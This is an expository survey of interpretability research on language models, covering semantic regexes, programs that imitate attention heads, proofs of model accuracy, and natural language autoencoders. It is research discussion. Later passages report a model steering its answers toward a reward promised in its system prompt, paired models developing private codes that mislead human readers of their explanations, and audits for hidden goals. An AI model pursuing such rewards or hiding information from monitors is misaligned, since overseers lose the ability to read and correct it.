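Participants in Boggust and colleagues' study generally understood semantic regexes after a short description and one example. Boggust and colleagues therefore dispute Huang and colleagues' earlier assumption that a formal language would require special training. Participants also asked for clarification of the English more often than of the semantic regexes.

The participants were unusually well prepared, though. They all came from the researchers' own organisation, and people who work with language models are likely to be familiar with ordinary regexes. They also had a summary of the notation below each question.

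The choice of features also made the task easier. The researchers kept only features whose two descriptions both scored above 75 percent on detection, then picked 12 and checked by hand that the descriptions were accurate. The study therefore shows that technical readers can use a correct expression with a key beside it, but it doesn't test whether they would notice an incorrect expression or be able to use a long one.

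Research on other formal languages is less encouraging. Developers interviewed for *Regexes are Hard* (2023) called regex syntax "cryptic" and "illegible gibberish". In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026), Prasad, Austen and colleagues gave 50 people with regex experience an English description and four candidate regexes, and asked which one, if any, was correct. Between 22 and 62 percent answered correctly, depending on the problem.

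In the hardest problem, a word had to consist of the letters "a" and "b", be at least two letters long, and have a "b" in every even position. Nineteen people chose a regex that accepts only words of even length and so wrongly rejects "aba". Of the 13 participants who used regexes regularly, none solved both this problem and another about dates. Experience evidently doesn't prevent people from missing edge cases, and we need to know about edge cases to test an explanation.

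Other participants classified example strings as acceptable or not, and software used their answers to eliminate candidates. On the hardest problem, this raised accuracy from 22 percent to 60 percent when the candidates were visible and to 72 percent when they were hidden. Examples might help readers of semantic regexes in the same way. For `[:field days of the week:]`, participants would have seen that the surrounding text matters if they had been shown a sentence that activates the feature strongly next to a bare "Monday" that hardly activates it.

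In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found that translating symbols into words doesn't necessarily help. They asked 62 people whether a set of logical rules would guarantee that a team won a game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45 percent of the time on average. They preferred the rules as English text, but were not significantly more accurate with it. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

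That task is much harder than reading `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` because it requires considering every plan the rules allow. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied a similar logic and found that researchers and learners made similar errors, most often when turning English into formulas. With semantic regexes, a language model does that step, and it makes its own mistakes, such as misinterpreting one of the basic parts.

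Short semantic regexes probably take little training to understand, at least for technical readers, while long ones might remain difficult even with training. Semantic regexes avoid much of what makes ordinary regexes hard, such as the difference between "zero or more" and "one or more" repetitions. They are also easy to read because the words inside the brackets are English, but those words can be as vague as any others.

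### Formal syntax, informal meaning

The semantic regex `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that activates on the names of famous musicians, such as "Taylor Swift". Boggust and colleagues point out that the regex wrongly implies "guitarist" would activate the feature strongly.

The definition of a field makes this mistake easy to make. "Blue" is a kind of colour and a guitarist is a kind of musician, but Taylor Swift is a particular musician. In another example, from the instructions to the explainer, `[:field run:]` matches "jog" and "sprint", which are similar in meaning to "run". A field can therefore stand for several relations, much like the word "related".

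It is unclear whether a field includes its own name. The instructions to the language model define a field as matching "a phrase X and its semantic variants", whereas the participants' version mentions only the variants. The model could reasonably accept the word "musician" as a match for `[:field musician:]`, and a person reject it.

Boggust and colleagues suggest extending the language with expressions such as `[:field musician.name:]`. The language already allows phrases inside a field, so the explainer could write `[:field name of a famous musician:]`. This would exclude "guitarist", but readers would still have to decide who counts as famous.

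A smaller gap in the language is that it doesn't specify whether symbols are case-sensitive. The explainer sometimes wrote `[:symbol fruit:]` and sometimes `[:symbol fruit:]|[:symbol Fruit:]`, so a reader who sees only the shorter version can't tell whether it excludes "Fruit". Case matters more for a word like "may", which names a month when capitalized. An optional flag for case could fix this, as it does in ordinary regexes.

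A program can match an ordinary regex exactly by applying fixed rules. In these tests, a language model did the matching, with the whole expression given as text in its prompt, so even a simple check for "p.m." depended on the model's judgment. One prompt included the example `[:topic German Language:]`, which a strict parser would have rejected because the semantic regex language has no component called "topic".

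The work could be divided differently. Huang, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Testing for Semantic Regular Expressions*, study a separate language with a similar name (and the lead author is not the Huang of the 2023 audit). In their system, a program handles the structure of the pattern. It consults an oracle, meaning an outside source of yes-or-no answers such as a language model or a database, only about categories. If $r$ is a pattern, $q$ a category and $O(q, w)$ the oracle's answer for the string $w$, with 1 for yes, then the denotation of the combined expression is

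$$D(r \wedge \langle q \rangle) = \{\, w \in D(r) : O(q, w) = 1 \,\}.$$

For `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, the program would look for strings that end in "p.m." and use the oracle only to check whether the rest is a time. Two language models might still classify "around five" differently, but the program would require "p.m." with either one.

The meaning is then exact relative to a given oracle, provided the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Language models don't always do this, so the researchers reduced the model's randomness and stored its earlier answers. Stored answers can still be wrong. If the model once classifies flour as a pizza ingredient, flour will count from then on, even if the model could easily have classified it differently. For days of the week, a list of seven names could replace the model and make the expression fully formal.

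This kind of definition also shows how much depends on the vague parts. *Sharp Two-Round Adaptivity and Round Hierarchies for Semantic Regular Expressions* (2026) notes that without negation, changing some of the oracle's answers from no to yes can only add strings to the denotation. We can therefore use a strict oracle that accepts only clear cases and a generous one that also accepts borderline cases:

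$$D_{\text{strict}} \subseteq D \subseteq D_{\text{generous}}$$

Every reasonable reading lies between the narrowest and the broadest. In the invented test of pizza and related foods, recall was 0.59 when only pizza counted and 1.00 when ingredients and other Italian dishes did too, and any reading in between must have a recall in that range. F1 can fall outside the range set by the two extremes. It was 0.74 for the narrowest reading and 0.72 for the broadest, but 0.86 for the reading that added only ingredients. Semantic regexes have no negation either, so the same bounds would apply to them if a program did the matching.

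Boggust and colleagues wrote semantic regexes for 1,000 features per layer and counted their components, which would be difficult with free-form English. Regexes for later layers had more components on average, with fewer lexemes and more fields. They take this as evidence that features become more complex and abstract with depth. It also means that a formal notation removes less vagueness in later layers, because more of each expression depends on how a reader interprets a field's category.

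### Polysemantic features

A semantic regex can describe a feature that responds to two unrelated things by listing them as alternatives, as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`. With more concepts, the expression becomes hard to understand. The paper's example starts with `@{:context syntax:}([:symbol by:]|[:symbol (:]|[:symbol last:]|[:symbol then:]` and lists more alternatives, ending with an arrow symbol. Someone could check text against such a list without getting any idea of what the feature does.

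Mu and Andreas sometimes got incoherent lists because their dataset lacked the right label. That is less likely here, because a field can contain any English phrase. The feature may be polysemantic, or GPT-4o-mini may have failed to find what the examples have in common. Either way, the incoherence is easy to see, whereas a fluent English phrase such as "common words and symbols in structured text" could hide it.

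The explainer's instructions call for one pattern that covers all ten activating passages, which makes things worse. Separating the concepts first is more promising. Boggust and colleagues suggest combining semantic regexes with a method such as PRISM, which Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues introduced in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025). PRISM gives a feature several descriptions, where earlier methods gave one, and scores how well they capture distinct concepts. If each description were a separate semantic regex, researchers could test them one at a time and discard any that failed without rewriting the rest.

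## Python programs that reproduce attention heads

A semantic regex needs a language model to decide what it matches, but a Python program can give an answer for any sentence without one. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write programs that imitate attention heads. They then put the programs inside the models the heads came from to see whether those models still worked.

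### What an attention head computes

For each token, an attention head computes how much information to take from each token in the text. In models such as GPT-2, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The head turns the internal state at each token into two shorter lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies each query by the available keys, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

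$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

$Q$ and $K$ contain the queries and keys, and $d_k$ is the length of each key. The result $A$, called the attention pattern, is a table in which row $i$ gives the weights for token $i$. For example, in "Lily said that she was tired", a head might put most of the weight in the row for "she" on "Lily".

Code can stand in for this step because a program can also take a sentence and return a table of weights. If every token attends to the one before it, a few lines are enough:

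```python
def previous_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[0, 0] = 1
    for i in range(1, n):
        A[i, i - 1] = 1
    return A
```

The head also computes what information to pass along, using a third list of numbers for each token. Hayes and colleagues' programs leave that step to the trained network. Even a perfect program would therefore show that "she" attends to "Lily" without showing what information the head passes between them.

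### Writing and scoring the programs

The method has five steps:

1. Record the head's attention patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.
2. Select the strongest 2.5 percent of the weights and list them as pairs of tokens in a prompt.
3. Have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write Python functions that reproduce the patterns. The functions can use standard software for analysing grammar.
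4. Run the functions and score them by how far their patterns differ from the real ones. Show Claude where the best function did well and badly, and ask for one revision.
5. Keep whichever version does better on new sentences.

Hayes and colleagues did this for every head in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, which gave them 1,664 programs for about $150.

They measured the final fit with a weighted form of intersection over union. If $A_{ij}$ is the real weight from token $i$ to token $j$ and $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the program's, the overlap is

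$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

Suppose a head produces these weights for a three-word sentence:

| | to "Lily" | to "hugged" | to "Tom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "Lily" | 1 | – | – |
| From "hugged" | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| From "Tom" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A program that always attends to the first token puts a weight of 1 on "Lily" in every row. Adding up the smaller of the program's and the head's weights for each pair of tokens gives $1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.5$, and adding up the larger gives $1 + 1.2 + 1.3 = 3.5$, so the overlap is 0.71. The previous-token program's overlap is $2.0/4.0 = 0.50$. It scores that high partly because the sentence is so short, since the first word can attend only to itself and the second word's previous token is also the first token.

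The overlap looks lower than the share of weight that the program places correctly. Each row adds up to 1 in both tables, so if that share is $s$, the overlap is $s/(2-s)$. In the example, the first-token program places 83 percent of the weight correctly.

### How well the programs fit

When Hayes and colleagues chose the best program for each head, the average overlap was 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for Llama-3B. At those overlaps, the programs put roughly 82, 85 and 88 percent of the attention weight where the heads did. BERT's heads, which can also attend to later tokens, were harder to imitate. The averages are somewhat uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives 61 percent for GPT-2 and 67 percent for TinyLlama, and describes Llama-3B's scores as "generally moderate".

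For 95.8 percent of GPT-2's heads and 99.9 percent of TinyLlama's, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. The program Claude wrote for the head itself had an average overlap of only 46 percent in GPT-2 and 28 percent in TinyLlama. Claude was therefore often poor at explaining the head it was shown, and much of the success came from searching a large library of programs.

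Searching a library of programs for one that matches a head is easier to defend than choosing the best reading of an English phrase after seeing the activations. A program makes the same predictions whichever head we compare it with, so we can test a good match on new text. But the search makes it harder to say that Claude understood a particular head.

Many of the matches are also simple, because a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads mostly attend to the first token, and a one-line rule can fit them well. Hayes and colleagues used random and uniform attention patterns as baselines, which are easy to beat on such heads. A baseline that always attends to the first token would be harder to beat and would show how much the more elaborate programs add.

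### Running the programs inside the model

A program could match most of a head's attention weights and still miss the few that matter. Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the real attention patterns with the programs' patterns while the model ran. The replacement values came from the explanation itself, whereas the 2023 test of neurons swapped activations between prompts and so used values the network had produced.

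The first measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token. Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16 percent. Using a simple positional pattern instead raised TinyLlama's perplexity by more than 1,000 percent after only 5 percent of the replacements. Programs with a higher overlap raised perplexity less, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model.

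The perplexity test used the same kind of stories that the programs were based on, so the team also gave the models six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Replacing up to 30 or 40 percent of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy.

For comparison, they assigned heads random programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. With a quarter of its heads replaced this way, TinyLlama scored 0.255 on a science test and 0.480 on a test of physical common sense, close to the 0.25 and 0.50 expected from guessing. The choice of program clearly matters. The categories overlapped more than the team intended, so some of the mismatched programs probably fit their heads better than they were meant to.

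Deleting heads is a more demanding comparison because, unlike a wrong program, it adds no misleading information. Earlier research found that models can do without many of their heads, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that some small gains in accuracy after replacement may resemble the effect of removing unneeded heads.

Replacement is also a weak test for heads that attend to the first token. In GPT-2, the first token can't receive information from later ones, so its internal state is the same however the text continues. A head that attends only to that token adds the same numbers at every position. A program can reproduce this perfectly, but we learn little from it about how the model processes the sentence.

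Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30 or 40 percent of heads. This claim seems too strong for heads that the model may not need. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, points out the related assumption that changing one part of a network doesn't activate a dormant backup. If other heads compensate for a bad program, the model's accuracy will make the program look better than it is.

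### What code gains over English

An English explanation can also be used inside a model, but only if another language model turns it into numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this with one layer of Pythia-160M. They first trained a transcoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Llama 3 8B then predicted the activation of each of the transcoder's 32,768 features using an English explanation of that feature.

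With every feature simulated this way, the model did about as badly as when the researchers set the layer's output to zero. Only 32 features should be active on each token, but when a feature was inactive, Llama correctly predicted that it was inactive only about 80 percent of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly activate about 6,500 features per token. Even at 99 percent, it would produce ten times as many false activations as real ones.

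Paulo and Belrose mainly blame explanations that aren't specific enough, though Llama may also have misapplied some good ones. Predicting thousands of features is harder than imitating a head that usually attends to the first token, so the result doesn't prove that code is better than English. It does show that even a slightly too broad explanation can badly degrade a model that runs on activations predicted from it.

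Code removes the reader from the prediction. A program for "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" has to return a number for a question mark, and whoever runs it will get the same number. It can even express the graded reading, which Mu and Andreas's formulas and semantic regexes could not:

```python
def activation(token):
    if token == ".":
        return 10
    if token in {"?", "!"}:
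        return 4
    return 0
```

This invented program also returns 10 for the dot in "Dr." if the dot is a separate token. That prediction may be wrong about the neuron, but it is unambiguous, and we can correct it by adding a condition to the program.

People still need English to navigate 1,664 programs. Hayes and colleagues had the language model sort them into six categories using their docstrings, the short descriptions at the top of a function. In Llama-3B, many programs in the same category behave differently. Some attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else, so "attends to the first token" is about as loose as "mostly from the 1980s". But a reader who needs to know the exceptions can run the code.

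However, reading the code isn't always enough to tell what a function will predict. If the function uses grammar software to find the subject of a sentence, its prediction depends on how that software analyses the sentence. The software may give the same wrong answer every time, and a reader couldn't see the mistake in the function's code.

### Code for neurons that respond to meanings

Attention patterns are a favourable case for programs because position, repetition and grammar are fairly easy to program. A program for "mentions of pizza and related food items" would have to define "food" and "related". A programmer could write a list of foods, use a dictionary that groups words by meaning, or ask a language model. A list would settle whether flour counts, but the neuron's activations might not match it. Asking a language model would bring back the problem with semantic regexes.

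Researchers had described single neurons formally before Hayes and colleagues' work. *N2G* (2023) and its successor, *Neuron to Graph* (2023), represent a neuron as a branching diagram of the tokens that activate it and the earlier tokens they require. One neuron's diagram includes "everyone" as an activating token, with "except" as the required earlier token. A computer can use the diagram to predict an activation for every token in a new text, so researchers can measure the precision and recall of these predictions directly.

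Such a diagram could easily include both "on Tuesday" and "on Facebook", a pattern that the explanation "days of the week" missed. It is less suitable for food, because it would have to list every relevant word and could omit foods that weren't in the examples.

Little work from 2025 and 2026 turns individual neurons or features that respond to meanings into complete programs. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The outline identifies 27 neurons that control how the layer processes a token, but leaves unexplained the roughly 3,040 other neurons that hold the knowledge those 27 direct.

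*SymTorch* (2026) replaces whole feed-forward layers with equations. It compresses a layer's inputs and outputs into a few dimensions, then searches for equations that connect them. The equations are exact, but their variables are mixtures of many neurons and needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise, so a reader could learn more from a less precise English phrase.

Some rules include conditions that an English description could easily miss. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* found a feature that activates on "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but much less if "twitter" appears earlier. An explainer given only the strongest activations would have no reason to mention Twitter. More than a quarter of features in GPT-2's first layer had such exceptions. These rules show which earlier words matter, but the features they activate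 still have no formal description of their own.

The most complete programs come from much simpler models. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers into a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. One of these models finds the most frequent character in a string, and its translation had 16,201,616 lines. They cut it to three lines by removing everything that made little difference to the output. The shortened program counts how often each character appears and gives the highest score to the most common one.

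A program counted as successful if it matched the model on at least 90 percent of inputs. Programs met this standard for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a model could handle longer inputs than it was trained on, and for 9 of 14 simple artificial languages where the same was true. The method failed when models couldn't handle longer inputs, perhaps because they relied on a mix of interacting shortcuts instead of a general method.

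The program's basic terms have no borderline cases, since a character is either an "a" or it isn't. None of these tasks requires defining a vague term such as "food". Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

### Causal hypotheses

A causal hypothesis also predicts how a neuron's activations affect the rest of the model. In causal abstraction, researchers write a small algorithm, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and predict the effect of changing that part.

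For example, a hypothesis about how a model names the next day might have one variable for the day in the prompt. Researchers test it by swapping the matching internal state between prompts, as in the 2023 test of neurons. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer measures how well the hypothesis fits. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) also describes causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs, choosing replacements that should not change the model's behaviour if the hypothesis is true. If the behaviour does change, the hypothesis is incomplete.

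A single score may not show where a hypothesis fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the inputs into those on which swaps usually work and those on which they don't, then looks for what distinguishes the two groups. This could turn a hypothesis that is right half the time into a more useful one that is right about a stated kind of text. An English explanation could state the same limit once the test has located it.

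### Proofs

Experiments cover only the inputs that researchers try. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to prove a model's minimum accuracy over all its possible inputs. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

Their explanation is that the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, and that it copies the numbers it attends to. If both claims were exactly right, the model would nearly always output the largest number, and we could prove this without trying all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs. The table shows how much calculation three kinds of proof required and the average accuracy each guaranteed.

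| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check attention and copying separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third loses much more because the explanation isn't exactly true. Small irregularities in the network hardly affect its actual accuracy, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a serious obstacle in larger networks.

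More recent proofs are still limited in scope. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the output of a small part of a network stays close to the whole network's output for every input in a chosen region, but they tested this only on image models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with language models and prove limits on how much sparse autoencoders and transcoders can differ from the layers they imitate. They treat each layer separately because current methods can't handle a full model, and in GPT-2 the differences were larger in later layers.

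These proofs cover the numbers a network produces, not the English names of its features. To prove that a feature responds to "pizza and related food items", someone would first have to define exactly which texts mention them.

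## Natural language autoencoders and newly coined words

People must define the terms of a formal language in advance. Two other proposals use words but determine their meanings through training. In a natural language autoencoder, a language model learns to describe an internal state in English while a second model learns to reconstruct the state from that description. In the other proposal, researchers coin a new word and train a model's representation of it.

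### Turning a state into text and back

The first proposal comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in May. A natural language autoencoder explains a model's whole internal state for one token at one layer, instead of a single neuron or feature.

The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the state in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to produce the original numbers. If $h$ is the state, $z$ the text, $V$ the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises the average squared error:

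$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right]$$

The researchers first rescale every state to length 1, so only its direction matters.

This loss does not require $z$ to be readable, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The team therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, and both copies train on these guesses before the main training.

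A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to this starting style. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain, it measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved since the warm start. In simplified form, the verbalizer tries to maximise

$$-\|h - R(z)\|^2 - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V \,\|\, V_0),$$

where $V_0$ is the verbalizer after the warm start, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance counts.

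Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the share of variance recovered:

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Always guessing the average state $\bar{h}$ gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start alone typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally used "rabbit" as the rhyme. The verbalizer's text for the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before it wrote the second line.

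To test this, the researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's state at the line break. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

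Like the 2023 swapping test, this experiment checks whether changing an internal state changes the output in the way the explanation implies. Succeeding half the time is fairly good evidence that "rabbit" corresponded to something the model was using. But the edit might have made "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned.

A second experiment makes that less likely. A user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and added the resulting difference to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and changing the state at random had less effect. But the setup was fragile, and the behaviour did not appear when the team used Anthropic's public interface.

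### Right theme, wrong details

The verbalizer often invents details, which researchers call confabulation. For a passage about Korean historical records, its explanation included a reference to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check such claims against the original text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or details, and most false claims were related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

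They therefore recommend reading the explanations for themes and not relying on individual claims. The phrase "pizza and related food items" was roughly right but had no clear boundary. These claims have the opposite problem, because they are often specific and wrong. The reader has to make them vaguer, and it is unclear by how much. If an explanation names the wrong Joseon king, the reader could take it to mean Joseon kings, Korean history or history in general.

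Training a model to make true claims can also make its explanations vague. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became "vague and hedgy", which makes sense because a claim that commits to very little is hard to prove false. Adding the reward only for the last 50 training steps worked better. Claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the explanations mentioned artificially inserted concepts less often.

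The explanations can still be useful when many of their details are wrong. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small Qwen model to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of its own internal states than when it read the document. With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations revealed less about a book's period and about how the model solved maths problems.

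### Does a paraphrase still work?

If the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a secret code, rewording the text should break it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, translated them into French and reordered their points, but reconstruction became only slightly worse.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) made similar changes to explanations from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and measured how much of the reconstruction score remained.

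| Change to the explanation | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | 89% |
| Hide function words, such as "the" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

The reconstructor evidently relies heavily on ordinary meanings, but it seems to use the general meaning of the text much more than its details. Dingeto also replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2 percent of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that matter, because the test can miss some. Still, if replacing a detail with a false one hardly affects the score, a good score is little reason to believe the detail.

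### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object that successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies a state, not that it describes the state correctly. They imagine an explanation made up of two claims: that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right state, in which case deleting the second part would not change the score. Replacing the second part with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, may also leave the score much the same if the reconstructor still produces nearly the same numbers.

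They draw on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how it presents that thing. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. When a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, only the first phrase shows how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from each phrase, the two phrases would score equally.

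Anthropic found that deleting true claims from an explanation harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The score therefore responds somewhat to truth, which seems to count against this objection. Šekrst and Geld reply that the deleted claims were all about the input text, not the purpose of a state. Deleting false claims related to the subject also harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, as we would expect if closeness to the subject helps reconstruction.

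They are right that the score can't verify a claim about purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat it as if it could, and they checked each of their case studies with another method. They also warn that the verbalizer is itself a language model, so it might infer things that the state doesn't contain, and nobody can trace a claim back to a particular part of the state. The objection matters most where there is no other check, as when a company audits a model for a hidden goal and has no record of the model's real goals to compare with the text.

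Šekrst and Geld suggest testing claims about purpose the way the "rabbit" claim was tested. A researcher would edit the claim, reconstruct both versions and add the difference between the reconstructions to the model's state. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the researcher should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, the model's behaviour can support or undermine the claim. The proposal is sensible, but the rabbit edit worked only half the time, so one failed edit would be weak evidence that a claim is false.

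### Private meanings

The two copies could also use words with meanings that other readers don't share. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The scores would stay the same, but the text would mislead human readers.

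The warm start and the penalty make such a wholesale exchange unlikely. Smaller private codes appeared in Dingeto's experiments with invented stories, where the facts were known exactly. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her in a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94 out of 1. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score, so the false words carried information useful to the reconstructor.

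Dingeto then used a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer. In the parts of the stories where codes had appeared, the share of words that affected reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True words still affected reconstruction. This is good evidence that the false words worked only as a code between the two models that had trained together.

Private codes seem to be a smaller problem in the released autoencoders. For Qwen, Denamganaï found that a reconstructor from a different family did no worse than the original. For Gemma, the original reconstructor did better in some tests, which suggests a partly private code.

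Denamganaï also tested whether explanations help a reader choose between a true account of a conversation and false accounts with one or two altered details. On his scale, 0 percent is the score with shuffled evidence and 100 percent is a perfect ranking. A language model that read the explanations scored 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. When it read the conversations themselves, it scored 92 to 100 percent. Readers of Qwen's explanations scored much higher, 58 to 74 percent, at picking out which conversation an account described.

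The internal state may also lack some details of the conversation, and the verbalizer could then only guess them. But in another test, the explanations never mentioned a hint given to the model, even though a simple classifier could detect from the state whether the hint had caused the model's answer.

The starting text also affects how plausible the explanations are. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers began with deliberately implausible explanations. The finished autoencoder reconstructed states nearly as well as a normal one but made only about a tenth as many plausible claims. Evidently, a reconstructor can learn to use false descriptions almost as well as better ones, as long as they vary consistently with the state.

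### An explanation as a range of states

An ordinary reconstructor turns each text into one exact list of numbers, even when the text, such as "pizza and related food items", could fit many different states. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a system called Flow-NLA, which treats a text as compatible with a range of states, some more likely than others.

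The range depends on how common each state is and how often the verbalizer would describe it with that text:

$$p(h \mid z) \propto p(h)\,V(z \mid h)$$

For example, suppose that states for pizza, mozzarella and lasagne are equally common. Suppose also that the verbalizer writes "pizza and related food items" for 90 percent of the pizza states, 60 percent of the mozzarella states and 10 percent of the lasagne states. Given that phrase, the probability is about 56 percent for pizza, 38 percent for mozzarella and 6 percent for lasagne.

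This is much like giving a vague sentence a denotation. Huang and colleagues used a set of strings, each either in or out, whereas this set contains internal states that belong to it by degrees. These degrees are probabilities, not the degrees of truth in some theories of vagueness. They also depend on how one verbalizer uses the phrase, not on how English speakers do, so a person couldn't use them to decide whether flour counts.

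The verbalizer's use of words also changes during training. Over the first 200 updates, the reconstructor's score improved by 38.8 units on text from the newer verbalizer but by only 5.7 units on text from the original one. The reconstructor was evidently learning the new usage.

Lek and colleagues show why a single best guess can fail to reflect useful information in a text. Suppose a state is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and the text narrows this to left or right. Left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the best single guess has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the text.

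Flow-NLA adds random noise to the state and trains the reconstructor to remove it with the help of the text. The verbalizer receives a reward for text that makes the original state easier to recover at many levels of noise. For example, if the noisy state lies between "right" and "up", the text "left or right" shows that the original state was "right", and the verbalizer is rewarded for that one bit of information.

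The table shows the share of checkable claims that a language model judged to be contradicted or unsupported by the source text. The middle column shows results from Lek and colleagues' repeat of Anthropic's method.

| Model | Released autoencoder | Repeat of the method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

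Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful for identifying properties of the source text. They were slightly better for predicting whether Gemma would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and slightly worse for predicting this in the other two models.

Flow-NLA is a clear improvement, but most of its claims still lack support. The new reward measures how well a text narrows down the possible states, and a false detail can do that if the verbalizer uses it consistently. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee true claims, and that differences in providers and in how the models were run make it hard to credit the improvement to the new reward alone.

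### New words for machine concepts

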